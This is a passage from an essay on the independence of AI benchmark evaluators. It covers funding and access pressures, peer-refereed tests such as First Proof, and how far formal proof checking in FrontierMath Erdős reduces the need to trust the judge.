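A nonprofit has no shareholders who gain when a model does well, but it still needs money and access. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's money to build FrontierMath at its scale, and the contract limited what Epoch could disclose. A grant from a funder with no stake in the results would be better. If a developer has to pay, several rival developers could contribute to a common fund, under a published contract that gives none of them the answers or a veto over the results. The need for access can create a softer pressure. An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model before release has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if it receives no money from them.

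Government institutes can pay their staff from taxes, and some can handle dangerous material that a university couldn't. They still depend on developers for access unless the law requires developers to provide it. Singapore's institute could run its private prompts on Gemini in an enclave because Google agreed to supply the model. A government may also want its own country's companies to do well, or have political reasons to play down a risk. These pressures would be easier to spot if institutes in several countries repeated the same test, but the institutes would also need to use separate judges, or they could all make the same errors.

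In a peer-run test, specialists write the problems and mark the answers, much as they referee papers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one such test, First Proof, in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own research but never published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and 30 referees assessed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

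This design is strong on both counts because no developer ran its own test and people did the marking. It is also slow, since the round needed between 78 and 117 referee reports and every new system needs more. Ten problems are too few to rank closely matched systems. Peer-run projects can also run short of money, as MathArena did when it skipped its July 2026 edition.

None of these types of institution is inherently independent. A nonprofit with a secret contract can be less trustworthy than a company that publishes its test and logs and discloses its interest in the result.

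### Can a test do without an independent judge?

Some tests seem to need no judge. If a proof checker, a program or a future event determines whether an answer is right, a biased evaluator should get the same result as an honest one, and anyone who doubted the result could run the check again.

The best case for this view is FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. It has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when the benchmark was made. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove a statement in Lean. No solutions existed, so nobody could have leaked one or put a wrong one in the answer key. A separate program, Comparator, rechecks each proof in a clean environment and rejects any that proves a slightly different statement, changes a definition or assumes the result. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models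 solved none.

The objection that the need for trust has only moved is partly right, because someone still has to choose the task, its exact specification, the checker and the hardware. But some of these choices require much more trust than others.

**The task.** Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 that were still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls this approach "highly subjective". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of Bloom's. (In a Sidon set, no two pairs of numbers have the same sum.)

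A choice of tasks can decide a ranking even if every mark is correct. Suppose model A solves 70% of algebra problems and 40% of number theory problems, while model B solves 50% and 60%. If algebra makes up a share w of the test, their scores are

A = 0.4 + 0.3w and B = 0.6 − 0.1w

A wins if w is above one half, and B wins if it's below. A proof checker can't determine which mix is right. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a similar division of labour in another of its benchmarks, where programs verify the solutions but an editorial board selects the problems.

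Someone still has to check that each formal statement matches the original problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, so one developer contributed to a test of its rivals. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI admits that its staff aren't Lean experts and is looking for more reviewers. But less trust is needed here, because there are only 68 statements, they are public, and experts have to check them only once, however many models take the test. Finding the unstated requirements in SWE-bench Verified's tests took a much larger audit.

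FrontierMath Erdős checks proofs using Lean's core program, Comparator, and a sandbox that isolates the submission, and users have to trust all three. Many people rely on Lean for unrelated work, so plenty of them would want to find a bug that let false proofs through. A checker written for a single problem doesn't get that scrutiny. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its other open-problem benchmark because their checkers couldn't reliably recognise a correct solution.

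The evaluator also decides how many attempts a model gets and how much it can spend. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem. With more attempts, larger budgets and some changes to the setup, it solved five of the 68 problems at least once, or about 7%. Both figures are correct, but a developer would prefer the second. A valid proof also doesn't show who or what found it. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of the model, so buyers have to trust that the version on sale is equally capable.

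With a hardware enclave, the developer and the evaluator no longer have to trust each other, but both have to trust the chip maker and, as *TEE.fail* showed, anyone with physical access to the server. This is an improvement only if those parties have no stake in the score. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider.

Events are harder to influence than any of these. No developer can decide what a central bank does next month, but someone still writes the forecasting question and chooses the source used to resolve it. Resolving "Will there be a major cyberattack this year?" requires someone to judge what counts as major, while "Will the bank announce a lower rate on this date?" requires hardly any judgment.

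None of these methods can mark a translation, a legal argument or advice to a patient. Li and colleagues found more preference leakage on open-ended questions than on mathematics, so independent human judges are still needed most for the work that is hardest to check automatically.

When a program can do the marking, most of the remaining influence over the results is in the choice of tasks, and outsiders can test that too if the full list is public. Anyone could draw 68 problems at random from the 652 on Bloom's site and check whether the models rank in the same order. They would first need formal statements of those problems, and running them at $300 per problem could cost up to about $20,000 per model.
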